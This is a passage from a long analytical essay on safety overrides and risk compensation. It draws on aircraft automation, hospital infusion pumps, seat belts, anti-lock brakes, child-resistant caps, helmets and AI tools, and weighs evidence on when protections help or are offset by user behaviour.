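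The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that pushed the nose down when the aircraft met the air at too steep an angle. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The FAA (2020) explains that MCAS relied on a single angle sensor, so it also pushed the nose down when that sensor gave a falsely high reading. The pilots could counter this with a switch on the controls, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. Each push moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, however far it had already moved. After several pushes, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

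On the first aircraft, a repairer had miscalibrated a replacement angle sensor and nobody noticed. The 737 MAX had a second angle sensor, and an alert was supposed to warn the crew when their readings differed, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

The pilots could override each nose-down push from MCAS, but they had to recognise what was happening while the same faulty sensor set off other effects in the cockpit. FAA records show that neither crew managed this effectively. For the repaired aircraft, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high. It also stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough control to counter it. According to Boeing's *737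 Updates*, pilots can still override it at any time.

These changes put hard limits on the automatic function rather than on the pilot. They would be as useful in an Airbus as in a Boeing, because a computer that can override the pilot to keep the aircraft within its flight envelope can also force it outside if the computer's data are wrong.

### Infusion pumps in hospitals

Aircraft seldom reach their limits, so accidents provide little evidence of how people use overrides from day to day. Hospital infusion pumps provide far more. These pumps deliver a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, and "smart" pumps check the rate against a library of limits for each drug. If the nurse enters a dose above a soft limit, the pump shows an alert that the nurse can dismiss. Above a hard limit, the nurse has to change the dose or stop using the library.

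*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The researchers work for Baxter, which makes medical equipment, including pumps.

| Alert | Alerts per 100 infusions using the library | Overridden | Infusions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Not possible | 289,650 |
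| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 80,647 |
| Large change in rate | 20.3 | 97.8% | 55,601 |

Hard limits account for 68% of what Souza and colleagues call "good catches", partly because they count every hard-limit alert as a catch. Of the 3.8 million alerts that nurses could override, about one in 28 led to a change. The data do not show how many of these changes prevented harm or how many overrides caused it.

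*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) examined three years of records from one intensive care unit for newborns. Nurses overrode 79% of the alerts for exceeding a soft maximum, but changed or cancelled the infusion in the other 2,093 cases. Hard maximums stopped 160 attempts, some at up to 29 times the highest permitted dose. The researchers reviewed 20 of these attempts by hand and found that 15 were real discrepancies. In the other five, the nurse may have been running the pump fast to fill the tubing before treatment.

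Nurses could also avoid the limits altogether by using the pump's basic mode, as they did for 13% of infusions, partly because the library lacked many of the fluids the unit used. A hard limit does little if users can easily switch to a mode without it. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 63* gives the example of a health worker who seriously injures a patient by entering a wrong flow rate outside the library.

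Smart pumps also miss errors that stay within the limits, such as a rate that is wrong for the patient but normal for the drug. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites a hospital study by Husch and colleagues that found 37 infusions running at the wrong rate and 14 delivering the wrong drug. The researchers estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these 51 errors.

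### When an expert override does more good than harm

The case for letting experts override is that designers can't foresee every situation and that the person on the spot may know something the machine doesn't. The case against is that experts misjudge, that overriding becomes a habit, and that novices copy it. An inequality shows how these claims fit together. Offering an override reduces harm if:

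**chance the limit is wrong × chance the user then overrides × loss avoided > chance the limit is right × chance the user overrides anyway × loss caused**

Suppose a limit is wrong in one case in 100, and overriding a correct limit does as much damage as obeying a wrong one. Overrides then do more good than harm only if the user is more than 99 times as likely to override a wrong limit as a correct one. If the limit is wrong nine times in ten, even a user who overrides at random does more good than harm. But if, at that same error rate, overriding a correct limit does 100 times as much damage as obeying a wrong one, the user must be more than about 11 times as likely to override a wrong limit as a correct one.

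Soft limits therefore suit boundaries that people often have good reason to cross, and hard limits suit those that are dangerous and seldom necessary to cross. In the newborn unit, obeying a hard limit while filling a tube delayed the nurse by less than an hour, which can matter in an emergency, but breaking it by mistake could have given a baby many times the maximum dose.

An infusion pump can combine soft limits, which nurses can override, with hard limits, which they can't. Vadiei, Shuman and colleagues (2017), in *Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors*, studied five hospitals that added hard limits above the soft ones for drugs that raise blood pressure. The share of alerts that were effective rose from 23.0% to 37.3%, and the average overshoot beyond the soft limit fell from 188% to 95%. Some of the rise in effective alerts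 may be automatic, since nobody can dismiss a hard limit. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out the effects of other changes at the hospitals. The smaller overshoot is more convincing, because it means the largest doses became rarer while nurses could still go moderately above the usual range.

Experts who override a limit are not always judged right to do so. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of alerts shown to people prescribing drugs. Across the studies, prescribers overrode 46% to 96% of the alerts, and reviewers who later checked the records judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

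Whether overrides were appropriate depended heavily on the type of alert. In one study, prescribers overrode 93% of alerts about doses, and 88.8% of those overrides were appropriate, which leaves about 104 inappropriate overrides per 1,000 alerts. In another, they overrode 78.2% of alerts about patients with weak kidneys, but only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate, which leaves about 552 per 1,000. Local knowledge is therefore a good reason to override only some types of alert. All five studies that looked at harm found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

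Pilots can also misjudge by failing to override the automation in a rare emergency. The FAA (1996) reports that some crews in trouble turned to the automation, although designers had assumed they would switch it off and fly by hand. One crew tried to engage the autopilot in an extreme bank moments before their Airbus A310 crashed at Bucharest in 1995.

The same report mentions a study in which better adherence to procedures by the flying pilot could have prevented more accidents than any other measure examined. This is limited evidence against expert discretion, because the study did not count accidents that crews had avoided by departing from procedure. A successful departure, such as the China Airlines recovery, often leaves no accident to study.

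The evidence that overriding becomes routine is stronger. In one month, a single baby accounted for 75% of the newborn unit's alerts, including all 415 for one painkiller. A nurse who has dismissed the same alert hundreds of times has little reason to read the next one. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* makes the same point about prescribing, where false alerts can make overriding a habit and cause clinicians to overlook true ones. High override rates alone don't prove this, though, because nurses may have read the alerts and correctly judged them irrelevant.

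There is much less evidence that novices copy experts. The claim is plausible, because a new nurse who sees colleagues keep dismissing an alert will probably learn to ignore it. But the pooled pump records don't show who dismissed each alert or how experienced they were, so they can't be used to test the claim. Even without copying, a soft limit gives novices the same override as experts. A designer who wants to reserve the override for experts must require an unlock, and therefore needs a way to identify experts.

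### When the system does not know the user

An online service often knows little about a user beyond what they type. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has an under-18 version that blocks material such as graphic sexual content, but users can lie about their age.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it was introducing software to predict whether an account belongs to someone under 18 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). If OpenAI is not confident about a user's age or has incomplete information, it applies the under-18 settings and gives adults a way to unlock the full version (*Building towards age prediction*). Predictions can change over time, and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that someone who has been using the adult version may be moved to the teen version. OpenAI then sends them an email and a prompt to verify their age, and removes the restrictions if the check confirms that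 they are an adult.

OpenAI acknowledges that even the most advanced systems "will sometimes struggle to predict age". The statement does not give the error rates for teenagers and for adults, and both matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers, and the software places 90% of the teenagers and 10% of the adults in the teen version. That version then has 90 teenagers and 90 adults, while ten teenagers get the adult version. A more cautious setting might catch 98 of the teenagers but also restrict 270 adults, or 30%. For each additional teenager protected, about 22 more adults would face an age check or a restricted service.

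The unlock corrects only the error of placing an adult in the teen version. That adult has a reason to complain, but a teenager in the adult version may be happy there, so OpenAI has to rely on a later prediction to find the mistake. The unlock also checks age rather than competence, so a vulnerable 19-year-old can pass it as easily as any other adult.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends a method that doesn't require identifying the user. Because Claude usually can't verify who has sent a message, Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, advises imagining everyone who might plausibly send that message in that context and choosing the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. Some help is so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use it to harm others. Other help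 is fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little harm with it.

Most people who ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix probably want to avoid an accident, and the few who don't could read the warning on the bottle, so it is better to answer directly. A different range of people would ask how to produce as much toxic gas as possible, and an answer that is safe to give to the first question could be harmful if given to the second.

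This method avoids ID checks, but it treats people with different needs alike. A toxicologist may get less detail than she could safely use because others might send the same words. The method also relies on a guess about who the senders are and what they would do with the answer. If the possible harm is a million times the benefit to an ordinary user, the right response depends on whether one sender in 10,000 or one in ten million would cause it, and nobody can observe that difference directly.

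### Limiting the override itself

An override should set aside as little protection as possible. A nurse who dismisses a soft limit changes one dose, whereas basic mode removes nearly all of the pump's safety checks. A better way to fill tubing quickly would be a separate function that pumps only enough liquid for the tube and then stops, leaving the limits for the patient's treatment on. Rogers's half-G button was similarly narrow, since each press would have given the pilot a little more room and left the other protections in place.

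An override should also expire, because the reason for it may disappear. How long it lasts should depend on how often the same reason comes up. For the baby who set off 415 alerts for one drug, letting an approved dose stand until the next 12-hour shift, or until somebody changed it, would have cut the repeated alerts for that dose to at most 62 in a month. Nurses might then have paid more attention to an alert for a new dose. But expiry is dangerous if the protection itself is faulty. On the 737 MAX, each override lasted only five seconds before MCAS acted again on the same bad reading.

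A record of overrides lets the designer find badly set limits. Melton and colleagues used pump records to see how often nurses avoided the library, and learned from talking to them that it lacked fluids they needed. The remedy was to add those fluids to the library rather than add more warnings. A record should include the reason for each override and what happened to the patient, because counts alone aren't enough to tell whether a nurse was careless or a limit was badly chosen.

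Overriding a protection should take more effort when a wrong override could do more harm. Like the confirmation step for beginners, an extra check has to save more time on average than it takes. If one override in ten is wrong, the check catches half of these, and each error leads to an hour of extra care, the check can take up to three minutes. If only one override in 100 is wrong, it should take no more than 18 seconds. A dose slightly above the usual range might need one tap, while a dose several times higher might need a second nurse to enter it independently. Requiring the second nurse every time would give staff another reason to use basic mode, just as some software developers switch off approval prompts that appear constantly.

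Overriding a protection in an emergency should not require a delay. A pilot trying to avoid a mountain has no time to enter a reason or wait for a colleague to agree. The Boeing 777's heavy control wheel suits this situation better, because overcoming its resistance takes strength but almost no time.

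## Risk compensation among protected users

People can leave a protection in place but take more risks because they feel safer, like a driver who goes faster because she is wearing a seat belt. This is called risk compensation. In a lecture on injury prevention, the road-safety researcher James Hedlund describes it as the theory that people "use up" the additional safety.

Risk compensation can be rational. A driver with better brakes may drive faster at the same risk to herself as before, and she may prefer the saved time to extra safety. A pedestrian, however, gets none of the saved time and has to cross in front of a faster car.

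Risk homeostasis, proposed by the psychologist Gerald Wilde in 1982, is a much stronger claim than risk compensation. Wilde argued that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it. Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* compares this to a thermostat, which switches on when the temperature leaves its set point. If Wilde is right, safer equipment will not reduce accidents in the long run unless it also changes how much risk people want. Risk compensation can be of any size, so a driver might give up a tenth of the benefit of her seat belt and keep the rest. Evidence that people drive a little faster when they feel safe therefore supports risk compensation but not homeostasis.

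Other changes in protected people can look similar from outside. Suppose a driver gets a car that brakes automatically.

| Term | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | She chooses to take more risk | She follows the car in front more closely |
| Moral hazard | She takes less care because someone else bears the loss | She parks carelessly because her insurer pays for scratches |
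| Automation complacency | She stops checking a system that usually works | She assumes the car has seen a cyclist |
| Loss of skill | She becomes less able to do the task | She brakes too late in a borrowed car without the system |

One way to tell risk compensation from lost skill is to give a driver who is used to automatic braking a car without it, and tell her it is missing. A driver who was only compensating can leave a bigger gap straight away, but one who has lost skill may brake too late however careful she tries to be.

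### The break-even test

Whether risk compensation cancels a protection depends on how much the protection achieves in the first place. Suppose it cuts the harm of each error by a fraction *r*, and people respond by making *k* times as many errors:

**harm with the protection ÷ harm without it = k × (1 − r)**

A protection that cuts the harm of each error by a fraction *r* reduces total harm as long as users make fewer than 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) times as many errors as before. If it halves the harm of each error, users have to make twice as many errors to cancel the benefit. If it cuts the harm by only 10%, about 11% more errors are enough. A table saw brake that prevents 90% of the harm would still help unless users touched the blade at least ten times as often.

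The formula assumes that the extra errors are no worse than the old ones. This is doubtful for speeding, because a faster car is more likely to crash and hits harder. In that case *r* has to be smaller than the figure from a laboratory test at a fixed speed.

Novices and experts may respond differently to a new protection. Suppose novices make 50 errors in 1,000 uses and experts make five, and each error wastes an hour. The protection cuts that to 24 minutes. Most novices' errors come from not knowing what to do, so feeling safer changes their behaviour only slightly, and they make 1.2 times as many errors. Experts know how to use the extra safety to work faster, and they make three times as many.

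| | Hours lost before | Hours lost after |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, per 1,000 uses | 50 | 50 × 1.2 × 0.4 = 24 |
| Experts, per 1,000 uses | 5 | 5 × 3 × 0.4 = 6 |

With the protection, the novices lose less than half as much time as before, while the experts lose slightly more. Total harm still falls unless experts account for more than about 96% of uses. A study that measured only the average would show a benefit and miss the experts' added loss, while a study of experts alone would show only harm.

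### Peltzman and the car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that absorb energy, windscreens that resist penetration, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineers expected these to save many lives.

The economist Sam Peltzman disputed this. His *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) reported evidence broadly consistent with some increase in drivers' risk-taking since the rules came in. His journal article of the same year went further, and the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident about, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". By his account, fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and others outside them died, and the two changes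 cancelled out.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, points out that Peltzman relied on trends in published death figures and their relation to economic and other variables. The theory of risk compensation requires that the cars that hit the extra pedestrians had the new safety equipment, but such trends can't show whether they did.

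*Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) uses data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978, adjusted for vehicle type and age. Cars that had to meet the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile and somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists. Robertson estimates the total reduction at about 37,000 deaths.

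This is hard to reconcile with complete cancellation. It doesn't rule out partial compensation, because some of the new equipment, such as the dual brakes, could also prevent collisions with pedestrians. If the brakes prevented ten pedestrian deaths and reckless driving added four, the total would still fall by six.

### Seat-belt laws

Seat belts allow a cleaner test of risk compensation because they protect only the people inside the car. If belts make drivers careless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise as more drivers wear them.

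Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, tested for risk compensation with data from all 50 US states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. New York's law took effect in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had passed one. Because the states acted at different times, the researchers could compare states that had just changed their laws with those that had not, while controlling for lasting differences between states and nationwide changes from year to year.

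Cohen and Einav used only the changes in belt use that the laws brought about, because simply comparing belt use with deaths is misleading. In these data, places with higher belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars, but the danger may cause the belt use, since people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. They estimated that each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 car occupants a year, and the effect on people outside cars was not statistically significant.

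A result that is not statistically significant does not rule out an effect. Converted into lives in the same way, the main estimate for people outside cars is about 18 extra deaths for each percentage point, with an uncertainty range from about 18 fewer deaths to about 55 more. Another version of the analysis suggests a small decrease. Even 55 extra deaths would cancel only about 40% of the benefit to occupants, so the results are consistent with partial compensation but not with homeostasis.

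Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the official estimate of 5,536. Careless driving could explain part of the gap. Suppose a belt prevents 45% of deaths, in the middle of the range from laboratory studies, and everyone starts with the same risk. If compensation explained the whole difference between this laboratory figure and the lives actually saved, newly belted people would be having about 1.3 to 1.6 times as many serious crashes. The belt would still help them, because the break-even point is about 1.8. Other explanations are possible. For example, observers count belts at intersections in daylight, and some drivers may leave them off at night.

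Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, later reproduced the original results and added 22 years of data, during which 21 states strengthened their laws so that police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt. Laws that allow such stops were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among car occupants. Most of their estimates show no effect on people outside cars, but when they weighted states by population, upgrading to the stronger law was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions of the analysis. Compensation therefore remains possible, though most of the evidence is against a large effect.

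Experiments on individual drivers find changes in behaviour. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?*, by a researcher who had studied the question with go-karts, describes a Dutch experiment in which people who habitually refused to wear seat belts drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later when they buckled up at the experimenter's request. This is consistent with the death figures, because a driver can speed up a little and still be much safer with a belt than without one. The go-kart researcher concludes that compensation does not cancel the benefit of protection. Committed non-wearers are also an unusual group, and wearing a belt at an experimenter's request is different from wearing one out of years of habit.

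### Munich taxis with anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. Unlike a seat belt, they help before a crash, and the driver can feel them working. Hansson mentions that drivers with better brakes are known to have driven faster or braked later.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports the best-known test of risk compensation, in which researchers randomly assigned drivers in a Munich taxi fleet to taxis with and without anti-lock brakes. Random assignment matters because private buyers who choose better brakes may already drive differently. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how safe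 they were in certain conditions.

In *Target Risk*, Wilde reports that the fleet's taxis had 747 accidents and that those with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference was not statistically significant. Wilde takes this as support for risk homeostasis.

The study was too small to support such a strong conclusion. If both groups of taxis covered the same distance and had 747 accidents in all, the difference between the groups would vary by about 27 accidents by chance. Brakes that prevented 6% of accidents would produce a difference of only about 23, so the researchers could easily have missed a benefit of that size.

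The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, found in its long-term study that antilock brakes reduced crashes involving cars by about 6%. Fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13% and those with other vehicles on wet roads by 12%, but fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9%. In earlier crash data, extra single-vehicle crashes almost completely offset the benefits, and NHTSA noted that people driving faster might be the reason.

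Drivers with anti-lock brakes may have more accidents for reasons other than driving faster. Britain's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) found that women and older men had more accidents in cars with anti-lock brakes, even if they knew about the system. One explanation TRL suggests is that younger men tend to be stronger. Anti-lock brakes work best when the driver pushes the pedal hard and keeps it down, and some drivers may have been unable to do this. Brakes that need less force might help these drivers, but a warning against speeding would not.

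### Did child-resistant caps make parents careless?

Child-resistant caps may make parents less careful, which puts their children at risk rather than themselves. Since 1972, US rules have required such caps on aspirin and some other drugs. In 1984 the economist Kip Viscusi argued that they had a "lulling effect". He found that the caps had no significant effect on aspirin poisonings and that poisonings from other painkillers had risen. He thought some parents left the caps off because they were hard to open, or left bottles within reach because they thought the caps were childproof, and that this carelessness then spread to medicines without safety caps.

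If Viscusi is right about the spread, the break-even test has to include the unprotected products. A cap could reduce aspirin poisonings and still do harm overall if parents became careless about the other products in the cupboard. Viscusi (1985), in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, argued more broadly that neither national figures nor data on particular products gave clear evidence of a significant benefit from the Consumer Product Safety Commission's actions, and that any benefit was too small to estimate reliably.

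Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Commission, did find a benefit when he studied child deaths from prescription drugs, which have needed child-resistant packaging since 1974. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996), he credited the packaging with a 45% decrease in the number of children dying each year from swallowing these drugs, or about 460 lives saved. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* gives an estimate of about 700 lives saved for aspirin and prescription medicines together, after allowing for the general decline in accidental deaths among children and for changes in how much medicine people took.

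The Commission was judging its own rule, so its figures call for some caution. But Viscusi's results don't refute them, because the two sides measured different things. Viscusi counted poisonings, mainly from aspirin and similar painkillers, and most poisonings are not fatal. If a cap slows a child down, he may swallow two pills instead of 20, which would prevent a death but still count as a poisoning. Both sides also had to estimate what would have happened without the caps. This is especially hard for aspirin, because around the same time manufacturers agreed to put fewer children's tablets in each bottle.

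There is good evidence that child-resistant caps saved children's lives, and weaker evidence that they made parents less careful. More recent data support part of Viscusi's explanation. *Caregivers to blame for half of kids poisoned by prescription medications* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2020) reports on calls to five US poison centres over seven months in 2017. In more than half of the cases where a child of five or under had swallowed prescription pills, an adult had already taken the pills out of their child-resistant packaging.

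A grandmother may move her pills from a child-resistant bottle to a weekly organiser to remember which ones she has taken, or because she struggles with the cap, as some older adults do. Neither reason is risk compensation. She needs an organiser that is child-resistant but easy for her to open.

### Bicycle and ski helmets

Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, searched for every peer-reviewed study with data on whether helmets make cyclists reckless, as opponents of compulsory helmets often argue. Of the 23 studies they found, 18 did not support the claim, three had mixed results and two supported it.

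The two studies that support risk compensation among cyclists came from the same British laboratory, and neither measured how cyclists ride. In the first, drivers left less room when they overtook a researcher who was wearing a helmet, so any change in risk came from the drivers. When other researchers later reanalysed the data, sorting the drivers by whether they had left at least a metre, the effect disappeared. The second study measured risk-taking with a computer game in which people inflated a balloon.

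The case is weaker than the count of 18 against two suggests. Ten of the studies suggest that helmet wearers behave more safely than other cyclists, for example by drinking less before they ride. But careful people may be more likely to buy helmets, so these comparisons don't show how wearing a helmet changes someone's behavior. Only three studies measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet.

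In one of those three studies, from Norway, people who normally wore helmets rode more slowly without one, while people who were not used to helmets rode at the same speed either way. Esmaeilikia and colleagues don't count the first result as risk compensation, because taking a helmet off is different from putting one on. That seems too strict, since the same people did ride faster with a helmet, although they may have slowed down without one just because they felt unusually exposed. The result for people not used to helmets matters more for a helmet law, which mostly affects people who don't already wear one.

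Even if helmets made cyclists somewhat reckless, they would probably still reduce head injuries. The Australian news site Crikey reports on a review of 40 studies covering 64,000 injured cyclists, in which helmets reduced the odds of serious head injury by 69% and of facial injury by 33%. Treating these odds as risks, cyclists would need to crash about 3.2 times as often to cancel the benefit for serious head injuries, and 1.5 times as often for facial injuries. But helmets don't protect legs, so any increase in crashes would mean more broken legs. Researchers therefore need to weigh the protection from helmets against any increase in crashes for each type of injury before adding up the results.

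The 2023 review *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* concludes that it is unclear whether changes in behaviour make injuries more or less common, but that the drop in deaths and serious injuries is likely to outweigh any effect of those changes.

*Are Risk-Taking and Ski Helmet Use Associated with an ACL Injury* reports helmet use and skill among recreational skiers who described themselves as risky or cautious. Helmet use was nearly the same in both groups, at 96% of the risky skiers and 95% of the cautious ones, but 94% of the risky skiers were in the more skilled group, compared with 72% of the cautious ones. Only 24 of the 528 skiers had no helmet, so the study provides little evidence about helmets. The results suggest that skill and risk-taking go together, as in the invented example of experts who use extra safety to go faster, though the skiers may have become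 skilled by being bold.

### Why the results differ

Hedlund proposes four conditions that make risk compensation more likely. People have to know the protection is there (visibility), and it has to affect them noticeably (effect). They also need a reason to take more risk (motive) and the freedom to do so (control).

These conditions help explain several of the results. A driver can't see that her steering column would collapse in a crash, so she is unlikely to drive faster because of it. This counts against Peltzman's explanation for much of the equipment he studied. Drivers can notice anti-lock brakes whenever they act, however, and a taxi driver who gets to the next passenger sooner earns more. In *Target Risk*, Wilde reports that accidents fell considerably after the taxi company made drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with especially bad records. These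 measures gave drivers less to gain from taking risks, while the brakes stayed the same.

The table saw brake also leaves its user with a reason to be careful, because each activation costs money. A designer worried about risk compensation can therefore prevent serious harm but keep a small, harmless penalty for each error.

Hedlund's four conditions work less well for seat belts. By those conditions, belts should produce a fair amount of compensation, because drivers can see and feel them, they can save time by driving faster, and police can't watch them all day. But belt laws produced little compensation that researchers could detect. One possible reason is that a belt changes nothing about an ordinary journey, whereas better brakes change every hard stop, but this explanation came after the results. The four conditions are a good checklist for finding likely problems, but nobody has shown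 that they can predict *k*.

Users of the same protection also have different motives. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, compared speeding tickets for 6,318 car models in Israel, covering 2.6 million cars. Models with systems that warn the driver about leaving the lane, getting too close to the car in front, or nearby pedestrians had about 11% to 14% more speeding tickets. The difference was evident only among drivers prone to violations, as judged by their parking tickets.

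The data are for car models rather than individual drivers, so they can't show that anyone sped up after getting the warnings. People who like to drive fast may also buy newer and better-equipped cars. A 14% rise in speeding tickets also doesn't mean that crashes rose by 14%. Still, if the pattern is real, it would be better to limit the speed of the few drivers who respond to the warnings by speeding than to take the warnings away from everyone.

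### Guardrails, complacency and lost skill with AI

Some protections around AI systems meet all of Hedlund's conditions. Suppose a programmer lets an AI agent work on a copy of her files so it can't damage the originals. She knows about the copy, it saves her from worrying, she finishes sooner if she approves every command without reading it, and nobody stops her. Approving everything is sensible while the agent has only the copy, but it becomes dangerous if she keeps the habit when the agent has access to the originals, much as Viscusi thought parents became careless with bottles that had no safety cap.

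A direct test of risk compensation would randomly give some users of the same agent a working copy or an undo function, and tell them about it. Researchers would compare how many risky commands each group approved, how much damage remained after any recovery, and what the protected users did after the protection was removed. Counting approvals would not be enough, since people could approve twice as many risky commands and still lose less work. Evidence from seat belts and helmets can't replace such a test, because reading an agent's commands takes effort all day, while driving at a safe speed is mostly a habit.

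Automation complacency could lead to the same careless approvals even if the programmer doesn't choose to take more risk. She may intend to read each command but pay less attention after the first hundred prove harmless. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues asked people to watch an automated system for failures while doing other tasks. People whose system was consistently reliable missed more of its failures than people whose system alternated between high and low reliability. This problem disappeared when watching was their only task.

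In the expected-harm formula, complacency raises the chance that nothing stops an error. A weak check can therefore do harm by replacing a better one. Suppose a reviewer who catches half of the errors in some documents gets a tool that catches 90% of them. Even if she then stops checking altogether, only 10% get through instead of 50%. But if the tool catches only 40% and she stops checking, 60% get through, which is more than without the tool.

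Two studies of AI are about ability, though they may seem to show risk compensation. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It covered only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

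The AI was switched off in all of these examinations, and the doctors knew it. A doctor who had relaxed because the AI protected her patients would have had good reason to look more carefully without it. The drop therefore looks more like a loss of skill, or of the habit of searching thoroughly, than risk compensation. But the researchers did not randomly assign the patients, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of it. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose an ability. The study can't show whether patients were worse off overall, because it excluded examinations that used AI.

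In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, with half randomly assigned to use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time. Participants who asked it to explain things tended to do better than those who just had it write the code.

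These programmers had never had the skill, so they could not have lost it. They also hadn't chosen a riskier way of working, and nothing bad could happen to them in the experiment. A quiz straight after one short task is weak evidence of what they would know after a year, but the result suggests a risk for beginners, who may come to depend on a tool before they can tell when it is wrong.

Users who have lost skill need different remedies from users who choose to take more risk. Making taxi drivers pay for repairs gave them a reason to drive more carefully, but a fine won't help a doctor see an adenoma that she no longer notices. She needs practice without the tool, preferably on recorded examinations, where a missed adenoma harms nobody.

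The value of practicing without the tool depends on how often the tool is unavailable. Suppose a tool stops 90% of harmful errors when it works, works 95% of the time, and leaves its users making twice as many errors as before. Their total harm is then 2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or 29% of what it was without the tool. About a third of this remaining harm happens in the 5% of the time when the tool is out of order and their work is twice as dangerous as it was before they had it. If regular practice reduced their errors to 1.2 times the original number, total harm would fall to about 17%.

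## How errors in AI answers differ from physical failures

Engineers developed safety reserves, fail-safe devices and independent barriers for machines such as boilers and brakes. Möller and Hansson describe four families of protection, and *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) proposes a counterpart to each for machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples.

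| Family | In a machine | Varshney's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | A model whose rules people can read, using only features that help cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves | A thicker vessel wall | A model chosen for its worst plausible performance as well as its average |
| Safe fail | The dead man's handle | A "reject option": the model gives no prediction and a person decides |
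| Procedural safeguards | Training and posted warnings | Software that guides non-specialists, and open code and data that outsiders can audit |

Readable rules help because a model can learn the wrong lesson from its examples. A model trained on X-rays from two hospitals might learn to recognise the hospital with the sicker patients rather than the disease. Someone who can read its rules can notice this and remove the misleading feature.

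Varshney's safety reserve compares a model with the best one possible under each set of conditions the designer thinks plausible:

**worst-case ratio = largest value of (model's error rate ÷ best achievable error rate)**

Suppose the best achievable error rate is 2% for adult patients and 4% for children. Model A errs on 2% of adults and 12% of children, while Model B errs on 3% and 6%. If 95% of patients are adults, A has the lower average error rate, at 2.5% compared with about 3.2%. But A's error rate for children is three times the best achievable rate, while B's is 1.5 times the best achievable rate for both groups, so a hospital that doesn't know how many children it will treat may be better off with B.

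Varshney wanted these measures for applications such as medical diagnosis and prison sentencing, and thought average performance was good enough for choosing news stories on a website. His mapping predates today's language models, and parts of it fit them poorly. Nobody can yet read a large language model as a list of rules. A separate program that explains the model afterwards is no substitute because, as Varshney and Alemzadeh point out, its explanation is not the rule the model uses. The reject option is easier to transfer, since a chatbot can decline to answer.

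Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to applying hardware methods such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to AI. These methods assume that parts fail at random, at measured rates. A valve sticks because it has worn out, and records of similar valves show how often this happens. Software does not wear out. If two parts of a program can change the same number at once, the program goes wrong whenever they do, and only a design change will stop it. Khlaaf adds that FMEA examines single components, so it misses harm that arises from the system as a whole.

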